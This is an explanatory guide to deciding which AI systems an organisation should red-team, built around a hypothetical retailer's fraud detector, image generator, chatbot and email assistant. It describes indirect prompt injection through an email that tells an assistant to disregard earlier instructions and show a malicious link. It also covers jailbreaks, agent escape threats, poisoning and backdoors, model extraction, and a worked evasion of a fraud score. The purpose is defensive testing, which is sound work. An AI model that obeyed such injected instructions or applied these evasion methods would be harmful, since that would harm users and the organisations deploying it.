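# Deciding which AI systems to red-team: generative models, chatbots and traditional machine-learning systems

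## What AI red-teaming is and what kinds of system it tests

AI red-teaming means testing an AI system by acting as an attacker, or as a user who runs into trouble, to find harmful failures before others do. The term comes from the US military, which in the 1960s used "red team" when modelling the Soviet Union's behaviour and "blue team" for its own side (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*). Computer security adopted the term for people who attack their own organisation's systems, and AI developers took it from there.

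There is no agreed scope for AI red-teaming. The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, defines it as organised testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, usually under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. That definition covers nearly any organised test. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, in *AI Red Teaming*, reserves the term for evaluation by third parties, which would exclude Microsoft's in-house AI Red Team, one of the oldest in the field. Feffer and colleagues compared six publicly reported exercises and found that they differed in their goals, the kinds of tester they used and what they disclosed. A wide definition is safer for deciding what to test, because a narrow one can exclude a system before anyone has examined it.

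### Penetration tests, benchmarks and validation

In a penetration test, according to NIST's *penetration testing* entry, evaluators mimic real attacks to get round the security features of an application, system or network. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes the Microsoft team's work, reports a finding of this sort that did not involve the AI model. An AI video-processing service ran an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, so an attacker who uploaded a doctored file could make the server send requests to internal resources.

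An AI red team may well find such things, as this one did, but it also looks for failures in which nobody gets past a security control, such as a chatbot that answers a suicidal user badly. Its results are also less repeatable. Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne said in CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) that the same attack on an AI system might work one time in a hundred, or ninety times in a hundred. Testers therefore have to run each attack many times and report how often it works.

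A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the model's answers, which makes it easy to compare several models. At Microsoft, teams other than the red team run benchmarks such as Toxigen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. But a benchmark covers only harms that someone has already thought of. To find out whether a new language model could run a scam by voice, Bullwinkel and colleagues got it to accept the objective, gave it persuasion techniques, and connected it to speech software so that it could talk with a victim.

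*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that automated attack methods blur the line between red-teaming and benchmarking. One example is RAMPART, a tool that Microsoft released in May 2026. Developers write an attack as a test, and the tool runs it on every change to the code (Help Net Security, *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*, 2026). An attack that a red team discovered last year can then become something very like a benchmark item, though somebody still has to discover new attacks.

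Model validation checks whether a model does its intended job. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, part of an open guide from the software-security foundation OWASP, describes it as running a test set that represents the intended behaviour and comparing the results with acceptance criteria. For a fraud detector, that could mean scoring last month's payments, now that the company knows which were fraudulent, and counting how many frauds the detector caught. Validation can also help with security, because a change in the results can reveal tampering with the training data. But it tests the detector on payments the company happened to receive, whereas a red team acts as a fraudster who notices which payments go through and adapts the next one accordingly.

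### Four systems in one company

Suppose that an online retailer has four AI systems, each of a different kind.

Its fraud detector takes the details of a card payment and returns a score, and payments that score above a threshold wait for a human check. This is a traditional machine-learning system, also called predictive AI, which means its trained model outputs a score, class, ranking or forecast. Customers never see it and may not know it exists, but attackers can reach it by buying things.

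The image generator is a generative model, meaning one that produces text, images, audio, video or code. The retailer has licensed it and plans to build it into an advertising tool. That tool doesn't exist yet, so a tester works directly with the model through a programming interface. The firm that trained the model is its developer, and the retailer will become its deployer when it puts the model to use.

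The customer chatbot is a product in which people talk with a generative model under an operator's instructions. The operator here is a retailer, which instructs the model to handle orders and returns and avoid other subjects. Only the retailer and the customer write the model's input.

The email assistant resembles the chatbot, but it reads staff members' incoming mail and can search their mailboxes and send replies. It is an assistant with tools, meaning a chatbot or agent that reads documents, mail or web pages, or acts through other software. An agent is a system that carries out a task over several steps, more or less on its own. Anyone who knows an employee's email address can give this model input by sending a message.

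### The model, the system and two meanings of scope

A red team can attack a model alone, or it can attack the whole system, which includes the instructions, filters, databases, permissions and ordinary software around the model. Microsoft did both before it launched its Bing Chat search assistant. According to its August 2023 account, experts first tested GPT-4, the underlying language model, and then dozens of people spent hundreds of hours testing the whole search experience. Tests of the model come early and show how people could misuse it and what its limits are, but not how much damage a failure would do, because that depends on where the model is used. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of one language model used both to help with creative writing and to summarise patient records.

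The 2025 paper *From Firewalls to Frontiers* goes further, arguing that teams should attack AI systems as whole systems, and that they often focus on the model and ignore easier ways to achieve the same result. This seems clearly right for the email assistant, since testing the model alone would leave out the assistant's permission to send mail. The image generator so far has hardly any system around the model to test. Microsoft's own work is mostly on systems. SC Media reports that 24% of the 100 or so products in the Bullwinkel paper were models, and the rest were apps, features, plugins and copilots (Microsoft's word for AI assistants).

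"Scope" also has two meanings. The scope of a programme is the set of AI systems that an organisation has decided its red team will test. The scope of an exercise on one of those systems specifies which version the testers attack, what access they have, how long they spend and what they look for. The retailer might put the chatbot and the email assistant in its programme, then spend two weeks on a single exercise to learn whether an outsider's message can make the assistant forward attachments.

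Most published advice on scoping is about individual exercises. Feffer and colleagues list questions to settle before testing starts: which version of the model is being tested, which safeguards are already in place, which vulnerability the team is looking for and why it chose that one. These questions apply only once a system has been chosen, and for a large organisation that choice is the harder part. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) records nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI features or products from July 2025 to June 2026, and a little over 100 red-team operations in 2025. The periods only partly overlap and one operation can cover several products, so the two numbers do not give a ratio, but the gap is wide. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's red team, told El País (*Neurocientíficos, militares y hasta un preso*, 2026) that no high-risk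 AI system is released without an independent test. How many systems that covers depends on what counts as high-risk. Practitioners also disagree on whether traditional machine-learning systems, such as fraud detectors, belong in a red-team programme.

### Microsoft's scheme for describing an attack

Describing attacks in the same terms makes systems this different easier to compare. Bullwinkel and colleagues use a scheme with five parts. The system is the model or application under test. The actor is the person the testers imitate. Tactics, techniques and procedures describe the attack at three levels of detail. A tactic is a broad stage such as reconnaissance, a technique is a method such as a jailbreak (a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse), and a procedure is the set of steps someone would need to reproduce the attack. The weakness is whatever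 in the system makes the attack possible, and the impact is the harm that follows.

Their worked example is an assistant that summarises a user's email, much like the retailer's.

1. The system is the whole assistant, including its access to the mailbox.
2. The actor is a scammer, who has no account with the company and needs none.
3. The technique is indirect prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in content that a model reads. (Microsoft's name for it is cross-prompt injection.) As for the procedure, the scammer sends an email with a hidden instruction to disregard earlier instructions and show a malicious link. The user asks for a summary, and the assistant reads the email and presents the link.
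4. The weakness is that language models often struggle to tell their operator's instructions from the data they are processing.
5. The impact depends on the link. If the user clicks, it might steal data or install malware.

The user is the victim of this attack, so a test in which the user types hostile prompts into the assistant would miss it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend planning from impact, even though it comes last in the scheme. A team first considers what harm the system could do where it operates, then works back to the ways of causing it. They argue that this makes findings more likely to reflect real risks than starting from a list of attacks. It also helps in choosing which systems to test, because an organisation can often name the worst outcome for a system before it knows any technique that would produce it.

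The actor need not mean any harm. In one operation, where the actor was an "average user", the team tested whether an image generator relied on stereotypes. They wrote prompts about people in everyday scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. In another operation, testers played people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who spoke of self-harm, to see how a chatbot responded. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when someone works to get it, and they note that most AI safety research assumes an attacker.

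The security vocabulary fits these cases poorly. The record for the distressed user lists "defense evasion" as a tactic, but a grieving person is not trying to evade defenses, so the label at best describes the testers' role-play. The scheme also has no separate entry for access, which matters a great deal when the actors range from a shopper to an employee with a login. A threat profile therefore sets out, for one system, who could cause harm, what access they have, which weakness they would use and what damage would follow. One profile for the fraud detector describes a thief with a stolen card who has no access beyond the checkout page. The thief exploits the model's tendency to score certain purchase patterns too low, and the retailer or the cardholder bears the loss.

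### From classical models to agents

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. At first, Bullwinkel and colleagues write, the team looked mainly for conventional security flaws and for evasion, in which an attacker changes an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. Its early tool for this work, Counterfit, automated security tests of AI systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Microsoft followed with Bing Chat in February 2023. Products began to connect language models to databases, tools and outside content. The attacks that the team had developed for older models did not work on the new ones, and Siva Kumar told CSO Online that the team's existing tool "broke".

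The team had to rebuild its methods. It wrote PyRIT, a framework for automating tests of generative systems, which Microsoft released in 2024. RAMPART builds on PyRIT to test agents. Harmful content took up a growing share of the team's work alongside security, and the team now includes a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist. The team ran 67 operations in 2024, according to DIGIT, and more than 100 in 2025.

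The wider field seems to have moved the same way. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes a decisive shift towards testing applications built on language models, while classical models stay in use for jobs such as classification and anomaly detection. Testers followed the new products, so the shift is not evidence that older systems such as fraud detectors have become hard to fool.

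### Key threats by kind of AI

The OWASP AI Exchange lists a few threats to test for in addition to conventional security testing. It groups them under predictive, generative and agentic AI, and NIST also has separate guidance for each.

| Kind of AI | Key threats in the OWASP AI Exchange's list | The retailer's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive: predicts or classifies from input data | Evasion; model exfiltration (theft of the model's parameters or a copy of its functionality); model poisoning (tampering with the data, the model or its supply chain during training) | Fraud detector |
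| Generative: produces text, images or audio | Prompt injection (manipulative instructions to the model); sensitive data in the output; insecure output handling (other software processes the output without proper checks) | Image generator, customer chatbot |
| Agentic: works in many steps, uses tools, keeps a memory, communicates with other agents | Goal hijacking; unauthorised use of tools; lasting corruption of the agent's memory; spread from agent to agent; escape of the agent from its limits; abuse of authority that one agent delegates to another | Email assistant |

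A system can face threats from more than one row. The email assistant contains a generative model, so it faces the threats in the generative row as well as its own. The list uses "prompt injection" for attacks by two people with very different access, the customer who tries to talk the chatbot out of its instructions and the stranger who hides a command in an email. The OWASP AI Exchange makes clear that the list is about security. A retailer that worked only from this table would not test its image generator with the prompt about the secretary and the boss, or check what its chatbot tells a customer in distress.

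Real products often combine these kinds of system. Microsoft observes that early generative applications were mostly standalone tools, whereas today's often combine several models with outside tools, data sources and services. Even a simple chatbot may sit behind a filter that classifies incoming messages as safe or hostile, and that filter can be a traditional machine-learning system. The OWASP AI Exchange therefore treats rewording a hostile prompt until it avoids detection as essentially an evasion test. If the retailer lets its chatbot approve refunds but checks each one with the fraud detector, a thief has to get the chatbot to agree to the refund and keep the request's score below the detector's threshold.

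## Listing an organisation's AI systems and deciding where each one ends

Before an organisation can choose which AI systems to test, it needs a list of them, and compiling one is harder than it sounds. The US tax agency, the IRS, listed 10 uses of AI in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025. Some of the growth came from adding older uses that had been missing from the list. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, 43 uses had begun before August 2022 but did not appear on the IRS's internal list until 2023 or later. The agency also started work on a tool for spotting insider threats in November 2022 but did not list it until June 2025.

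### Where to look

Most organisations start by asking their staff. The IRS sends agency-wide requests, and its policy tells whoever is responsible for a new use of AI to add it to the inventory as soon as managers approve resources for it. This method finds only what people recognise as AI and believe they have to report. Officials responsible for some of the tools missing from the inventory told GAO that they knew about the process but not that it covered AI bought under contract. Several of these tools help criminal investigators gather information online. Officials also said they hadn't known that ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities, was using AI.

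Purchasing records can fill part of that gap, since about 80% of the IRS's listed uses involved some contracting. Procurement officials pointed out that keyword searches can miss AI systems, because a contract usually describes the result the agency wants and may never mention AI. An official who had tried such searches still thought them feasible, and GAO suggested choosing the search terms with the AI governance team. Thousands of contract documents remained unexamined. The IRS already owned contract software with an AI-enabled full-text search, but procurement officials had no plans to use it for this. It is simpler to ask each supplier whether its product uses machine learning, and for what.

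Engineers can find systems that staff built themselves by searching code repositories for machine-learning libraries and calls to model suppliers' interfaces, and by searching cloud accounts for hosted models and saved model files. This search would find the online retailer's fraud detector even if its team calls it "the scoring service". The search won't show what a model is for, so somebody still has to ask the team that built it.

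AI features inside bought software are easier to miss. A supplier can add an assistant to a customer-service product in a routine update, without a new contract or any new code from the customer. Administrators therefore need to check the main products' settings, and check them again after updates. Tools that staff use without approval leave even fewer traces, perhaps an expense claim, a browser extension or traffic to a chatbot's website. A staff survey will probably find more of these tools if the organisation promises not to punish anyone. The red team may never test such a tool, but the organisation still benefits from knowing whether customer records are going into it.

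### What the US federal inventory contains

US federal agencies have to publish their uses of AI every year. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) released the combined 2025 list on 14 April 2026. It has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), and 1,818 of them are deployed or in a pilot. A red team working from this list would therefore find about half of the entries running. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilds the list from OMB's data file, lists another 1,479 as not yet in use and 314 as retired.

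Sources disagree on how much the number of reported federal AI use cases grew in 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105%, from 1,757 entries in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. Even the lower figure overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, mainly because the agency added research projects to its list, according to its spokeswoman in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

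Published breakdowns of the 2025 list mostly group entries by subject, which is little help in choosing a test. An entry in science, the largest category with 758 entries, could be an image classifier or a chatbot. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) is a better guide to the kinds of system. Across the 11 agencies it covers, generative AI rose from 32 of 571 entries (about 6%) in 2023 to 282 of 1,110 (about 25%) in 2024, so most entries were still other kinds of system.

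Of the 126 uses on the IRS list, 59 aim at internal efficiency, 43 at tax compliance and fraud, and 24 at services to taxpayers. Most of the compliance and fraud tools give a risk score or a recommendation, and an official then decides whether to pursue the case. Thirteen of the taxpayer services, about a tenth of the whole list, are voice bots or chatbots open to the public. They handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season, which a count of entries doesn't show.

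The federal list also has large gaps. It leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Brookings notes that agencies report on themselves, that some offices are unsure what to report, and that some entries lack the identifiers needed to track them from year to year. According to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, the Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, but FedScoop reports that the agency had deployed a machine-learning tool against loan fraud by 2021.

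OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report each of twenty common uses of commercial AI once, instead of listing every office's tool separately, unless a use counts as high-impact. This saves a great deal of paperwork, but the twenty uses include sorting incoming email, as well as drafting documents and searching the agency's own information. An email sorter processes messages from strangers, which makes it a more interesting target than many systems that are listed individually. A red team that groups tools this way should first check whether outsiders can supply a tool's input.

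### How the definition of AI changes the list

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Most disagreement over this definition is about the word "infers". Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. If the retailer has a rule that holds every order above €500 going to a new address, that rule is not an AI system.

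Simple statistical methods are harder to place. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, leave out four groups of systems. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems* and Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), both from law firms, list them with examples:

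- systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or approximate established methods such as linear or logistic regression (a program that allocates a telecom network's bandwidth)
- basic data processing (a database that sorts and filters records)
- classical heuristics (a chess program that assesses positions without learning from experience)
- simple prediction (forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average)

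Suppose the retailer's fraud detector is a logistic regression. It multiplies each fact about a payment, such as the order's value or the account's age, by a weight learned from past payments, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of fraud. On a quick reading of the first group, this is not an AI system, but the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues that logistic regression remains within the Act when it feeds decisions about people, such as their eligibility for public benefits. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) finds the line between the two kinds of inference unclear and warns that regulators and courts might not follow the guidelines.

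The Council's reading seems better for a fraud detector, because the Commission's first group covers systems that help with optimisation. A model that assesses customers' payments does something else, even if it uses the same mathematics. But a retailer can't be sure, and definitions change. In 2023, US guidance required agencies to list every regression model, however simple. The 2024 guidance dropped that requirement, so a model could leave the federal list without being changed.

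None of this matters to the thief with a stolen card, who can look for purchases that score too low whether or not the model is legally AI. It makes sense to keep a wider list for red-teaming than for compliance. That list can include any model fitted to data whose output somebody would gain from changing, with a separate column for the legal definitions it meets. (The duties that follow from those definitions are a later subject.)

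### What to record about each system

Most of the information OMB's form collects is for public reporting. It has fields for the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, the vendor, personal data and the date it went into operation. Scoping also requires knowing who can supply the system's inputs, what the system is allowed to do and when it last changed, and the form has no fields for these. The table shows what two of the retailer's entries might contain.

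| Field | Fraud detector | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pick out payments for a human check | Summarise and answer staff email |
| People affected | Customers and cardholders | Staff and anyone who writes to them |
| Who can supply inputs | Anyone who reaches the checkout | Anyone who knows an employee's address |
| Data it can reach | Payment and order records | Staff mailboxes |
| Actions allowed | Return a score that can hold a payment | Search mailboxes, send replies |
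| Model supplier | The retailer | An outside developer |
| Last change | Retrained last month | New model version last week |

Strangers can supply input to both systems, but only the assistant can send a stranger something back from an employee's mailbox.

The last row is the hardest to keep up to date. The retailer knows when it retrained its own detector, but a supplier may change the model behind the assistant without the retailer doing anything. The entry should give the exact model version, if the supplier discloses it, and the date anyone last changed the instructions, filters or permissions.

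An incomplete entry can still be useful to a red team, because a name and a contact are enough to start a conversation, though not to compare the system with others. After staff cuts in 2025, IRS officials accepted entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, because they preferred that to no entry. GAO, however, wanted key fields filled in from the start. It had found 62 entries on the IRS list with at least one quality problem, and nearly 10% of uses lacked a status or a stage of development.

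### Model, application or pipeline

GAO and the IRS also disagreed about what counts as one entry. One disputed entry covered a model first used to select tax returns for research audits, which two other business units later used to select returns for audits of suspected non-compliance. Another covered two separate tools for programmers, one that translates old code into a newer language and a chatbot that answers questions about code. The IRS regarded each entry as a single "use case scenario", but GAO thought both should be split.

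GAO's approach suits red-teaming better. A taxpayer whom the model wrongly selects for enforcement has a different complaint from one in a research sample. The code translator's mistakes might end up in tax software, while the chatbot's wrong answers go to a programmer who may notice them. A workable rule is to split an entry whenever the people affected, the sources of input or the permitted actions differ.

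The organisation must also decide how much technology each entry covers. The narrowest choice is to list only the model, but this can leave out parts of the system that an attacker could exploit. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Microsoft's red team attacked a video-processing service. The testers scanned the services that the application used and exploited a flaw in an outdated version of FFmpeg, a media library, so the attack did not depend on the model making a mistake. The fix was to update FFmpeg and move it into an isolated environment with no network access, and the model was not changed. An inventory that listed only the model would have left out FFmpeg, and a test scoped from that inventory would probably have missed the flaw.

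The widest boundary covers the whole pipeline, from collecting data to monitoring the finished system. The chip company NVIDIA took this approach in 2023. *NVIDIA AI Red Team: An Introduction* defines a machine-learning system as anything that involves machine learning, including the processes that build the model. Its components can include a data store, the web server that hosts the model and the software that acts on the model's output. The framework divides a system's life into eight phases: ideation, data collection, data processing, training, evaluation, deployment, monitoring and end of life. In each phase, testers can look for conventional security flaws, weaknesses of the model itself, and harm or abuse.

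NVIDIA sets such a wide scope because the phases depend on each other, so someone who compromises one can probably affect the rest. For example, MLflow, a tool that developers use to keep track of models, had no login by default, so anyone who could reach the server might be able to take over the machine. Developers also often saved models as "pickles", a file format that can run hidden code when someone opens it. NVIDIA suggested blocking that format outside development and converting production models to a safer one. In one of its practice scenarios, a company leaves its production models in a public storage folder and an outsider changes the files. If this happened to the retailer's fraud detector, testers who only made purchases at the checkout might see some odd scores but would be unlikely to find the open folder.

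The framework fits companies that train their own models, but a retailer that rents the model behind its chatbot can't inspect how the developer collected the training data. For most organisations, the best unit to list is probably the application, together with the parts of the pipeline behind it that they control. The fraud detector's entry would then run from the payment records through retraining to the human check. The chatbot's entry would cover its instructions, the returns policy it uses, any filters, and the software that connects it to orders. The organisation wouldn't have to test everything in an entry at once, since each exercise has its own scope.

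### One model under twenty applications

Large organisations often build many applications on one model. If the retailer had twenty applications on the same language model, testing each one in full would repeat a lot of work, but testing only the model would miss most of what differs between them. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that applications can be open to very different attacks even when they share a model.

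The solution is to keep two linked lists. Each model gets one record, with its supplier, its version and the results of any tests that don't depend on the application, such as whether it produces dangerous instructions when someone disguises the request. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that larger models can often read text in encodings such as base64, which represents data as a string of letters and digits, while a small model may be unable to. The team needs to check this only once for each model. If a small model can't read encoded text, further tests with encoded instructions would waste time.

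Each of the twenty applications gets its own record, which links to the model's record. The team tests what each application's instructions, data, filters and permissions add to the model. If twelve of the applications are internal question-and-answer pages with the same settings and similar documents, the team can test one to represent the group. An application that can issue refunds needs its own test. When the supplier releases a new version of the model, the team can use the links to find the affected applications, repeat the model tests once, and then decide which applications to check again.

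The US Department of Energy does something similar for commercial tools. Its *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* comes with a consolidated list of estimated licence counts for each category of use across the department. This is a sensible way to record common software, but a licence count doesn't show whether an office has connected the tool to a sensitive database.

### Testing a system that a supplier owns

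A deployer can usually test what it configures itself: its instructions to the model, its documents, its filters and the permissions it grants. It can do this with its own accounts and invented customer data. But access to a system does not by itself give permission to attack it. Sending hostile prompts to a rented model may break the supplier's terms of use, and the supplier may suspend the account. If the live chatbot runs on the same account, the suspension could take it offline.

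The retailer would need written permission from the supplier before testing the supplier's servers. Microsoft's testers could upload a malicious video file because they were testing their own company's service. If the retailer only subscribed to a service like that, the same upload without permission would be an attack on another company's network. The permission should specify the accounts, dates and techniques, and whom to call if something breaks.

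Useful contract terms include disclosure of any AI in the product, notice before the model changes, permission to run agreed tests, and access to the supplier's own test results. These terms are easiest to get before signing. The IRS officials who did not know that ID.me used AI could have learned it through a disclosure requirement.

Safe harbours, in which a company promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules, offer some protection to researchers who have no contract. Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that AI developers also promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a supplier from suing, and it is less clear that it covers tests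 for bias or harmful advice, which may involve no security flaw. A deployer with a contract should rely on written permission instead.

If the supplier refuses, the deployer can still test its own side. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a language model which receives untrusted input can produce any output. The retailer's testers could apply this by replacing the email assistant's model with a short script that always returns a hostile instruction, such as an order to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. If the mail software sends the invoice, the retailer has found a fault it can fix without the supplier's help. The system's entry should still record that nobody has tested the supplier's part.

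## Threats to traditional machine-learning systems

Once an inventory records who can supply a system's inputs, the next question is what they could do with that access. In NIST's taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) sort attacks on predictive AI by whether the attacker wants to stop a system working, make it give wrong answers, or get confidential information out of it. They note that predictive systems still make up most industrial uses of AI.

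An attacker's options also depend on what they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's structure and its parameters (the numbers it learned in training). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most submit inputs and look at the results. White-box tests show how a system could fail in the worst case, but some attackers, such as a thief at an online checkout, have only black-box access.

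### Evasion

To fool a trained model by evasion, an attacker has to control at least part of the input but doesn't touch the model. Let x be the original input, y its correct label, f the model, and L the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is. Training looks for parameters that make the loss small. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and looks for a change to the input, δ, that makes the loss as large as possible:

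maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over every δ in Δ

Δ is the set of permitted changes, and it varies widely between systems. In research on images, it usually contains changes too small for a person to notice. A malware author can change a file extensively, as long as the program still runs. Vassilev and colleagues point out that methods developed for images often produce impossible results in security applications, such as network traffic that no real connection could generate.

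How the attacker searches depends on their access:

- White-box attackers compute the gradient, which shows for each feature of the input whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. They then move every feature in the harmful direction, often in many small steps.
- If attackers can see only the model's scores, they can estimate the gradient by making small changes and watching the score move.
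- If they can see only the final decision, they can start from an input that passes and move it towards the one they want, checking at each step that it still passes.
- Attackers with no useful access can train a substitute model, attack that, and hope the result also works on the target. It often does, because different models tend to learn similar boundaries between classes.

Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. A script can easily send that many to a free online service, but a thief who has to make a card payment for each query would struggle to do so.

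Evasion matters most where a model's output determines whether someone gets what they want. Spam or malware that evades a filter reaches the recipient's inbox or device. Researchers have printed patterned eyeglass frames that let the wearer avoid face recognition or pass as someone else. A job applicant could evade a hiring model by filling a CV with terms the model scores highly.

A draft outline of security controls from NIST (2026) uses two example systems, one that screens job applicants' CVs and one that predicts when machines will need maintenance. Anyone who applies for a job can supply input to the CV screener. The maintenance model takes its input from the organisation's own sensors, so an outsider would first have to tamper with a sensor or break into the network. An insider, such as a repair contractor who earns more when the model predicts more failures, might find this easier.

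The main defences have drawbacks. Adversarial training adds correctly labelled examples of attack inputs to the training data, but it usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs and takes much more computing. According to Vassilev and colleagues, designing models that resist evasion and stay accurate is an open problem. A team that finds a way to evade a model may therefore have to recommend a change outside the model, such as a second check on large orders.

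### A fraud score with four features

Suppose the retailer's fraud detector computes a linear score, a weighted sum of four features plus a constant. Each feature ranges from 0 to 1, and the threshold for a human check is 0. One fraudulent payment scores 0.6, and the thief can change each feature by at most 0.25.

The payment is fraudulent, so the loss grows as the score falls. To maximise the loss, the thief lowers every feature with a positive weight and raises every feature with a negative weight.

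| Feature | Weight | Best change for the thief | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order value | 0.8 | −0.25 | −0.200 |
| Age of the customer account | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.125 |
| Orders placed that day | 0.3 | −0.25 | −0.075 |
| Card's recent refusals at other shops | 1.2 | −0.25 | −0.300 |
| Total | | | −0.700 |

Together, the changes lower the score by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 0.25 × 2.8 = 0.7. The score falls from 0.6 to −0.1, and the payment goes through. No other changes within the limit would lower the score further.

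But the thief probably can't alter the fourth feature, because other shops and the card issuer supply it. The remaining weights sum to 1.6, so the score can fall by at most 0.4, to 0.2, and the detector still catches the payment. The same weights therefore give a weak detector or a fairly strong one, depending on which features the thief controls.

These changes also have drawbacks for the thief. If an order value of 1 stands for €1,000, lowering that feature by 0.25 means stealing €250 less. The account's age is hard to change without buying or hijacking an older account. A thief who wanted €900 of goods and could change only the order value would have to lower it by more than 0.75 to get under the threshold, leaving less than €150 of goods. The detector would miss that payment but still prevent most of the loss, unless the thief repeated the attack with many stolen cards.

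Whether a model is worth attacking depends mostly on how many of its important features an attacker controls and how much the attacker gains after paying to change them. A team can estimate both from the feature list and a conversation with the fraud department before it runs any attack. The estimate will be rougher for a nonlinear model, because a feature's importance can vary from one input to the next.

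### Poisoning

Poisoning means tampering with a model or its training data. The attacker needs some influence over the data, the labels, the training code or the finished model, and benefits from the change once the organisation trains or installs the model. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish several types of poisoning by the damage they cause.

Availability poisoning makes the whole model worse. In an early example, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate emails. A filter trained on this spam learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate mail. An organisation can usually notice availability poisoning because the model's overall accuracy falls.

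Targeted poisoning changes the result for only a few chosen inputs, so it barely affects overall accuracy. A backdoor makes the model misclassify any input that contains a particular trigger. In one demonstration against face recognition, the triggers were ordinary objects such as sunglasses and earrings. The attacker has to add the trigger to some of the training examples and later to the input they want misclassified.

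An attacker may be able to poison a model without controlling the labels. Malware classifiers often learn from files that anyone can upload, while antivirus software supplies the labels. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records an incident at VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files. Someone uploaded many similar but not identical samples from one ransomware family, which led to that family being misclassified. Vassilev and colleagues also describe several campaigns around 2016 in which attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter. Both services kept updating their models from new submissions.

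The retailer's fraud detector could have the same weakness. If it retrains each month on past payments and treats a payment as legitimate unless the cardholder disputes it, a gang could place odd-looking orders with its own cards and never dispute them. The next version of the model might then score that pattern as safe. The gang would have to pay for the goods, though, and its orders might be too few among millions to affect the model. The detector's threat profile should therefore include how often the model retrains and on whose data.

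Maintenance systems face a slower version of this attack. Industrial sites often retrain the models that detect attacks on their equipment, because normal sensor readings drift as a plant ages. An attacker who already controls some sensors can imitate the signs of a future attack during the training period, so the model later classifies them as normal. The attack requires a lot of access and patience, but a missed alarm in a chemical plant could be much worse than a missed fraud.

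An attacker may also change the model directly, at a supplier or in an open storage folder. Vassilev and colleagues describe protection against such supply-chain attacks as a critical open problem.

### Model extraction

In model extraction, an attacker uses a model's outputs to learn its parameters or build a copy. The attacker submits chosen inputs, records the outputs and fits a new model to the pairs.

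The linear fraud score has five unknown numbers, the four weights and the constant. If the checkout displayed the exact score, an attacker could make five suitably different payments and use school algebra to recover the whole model. If the attacker can see only whether a payment was held, each attempt reveals much less. For large models, Vassilev and colleagues report that exact extraction is impossible, and that even an equivalent copy can require a prohibitive amount of computation. Attackers usually settle for a copy that gives similar results.

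Model extraction can cause commercial damage, because a competitor with a copy can avoid paying for a prediction service or for the work of building one. A copy of a security model is more useful for practising attacks on the original. In a case from MITRE ATLAS, researchers built a copy of Proofpoint's email protection system, studied what the copy responded to, and used what they learned to get messages past the real system. Query limits slow extraction, but a determined attacker can spread the queries over many accounts.

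A team choosing what to test should find out whether a model returns a precise score, a rough category or no visible output. Hiding the score makes both extraction and evasion harder, and it may be the easiest fix to make after testing for either.

### Membership inference and model inversion

The last two attacks threaten the privacy of people in the training data. In membership inference, the attacker has a record, such as a patient's details, and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. The simplest attack relies on models tending to fit their training examples better than new ones. It computes the model's loss on the record and guesses that the record was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold, such as the average loss on the training examples. Another method, which needs more computation, trains many imitation models, some with the record and some without, and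 checks which group the target model resembles.

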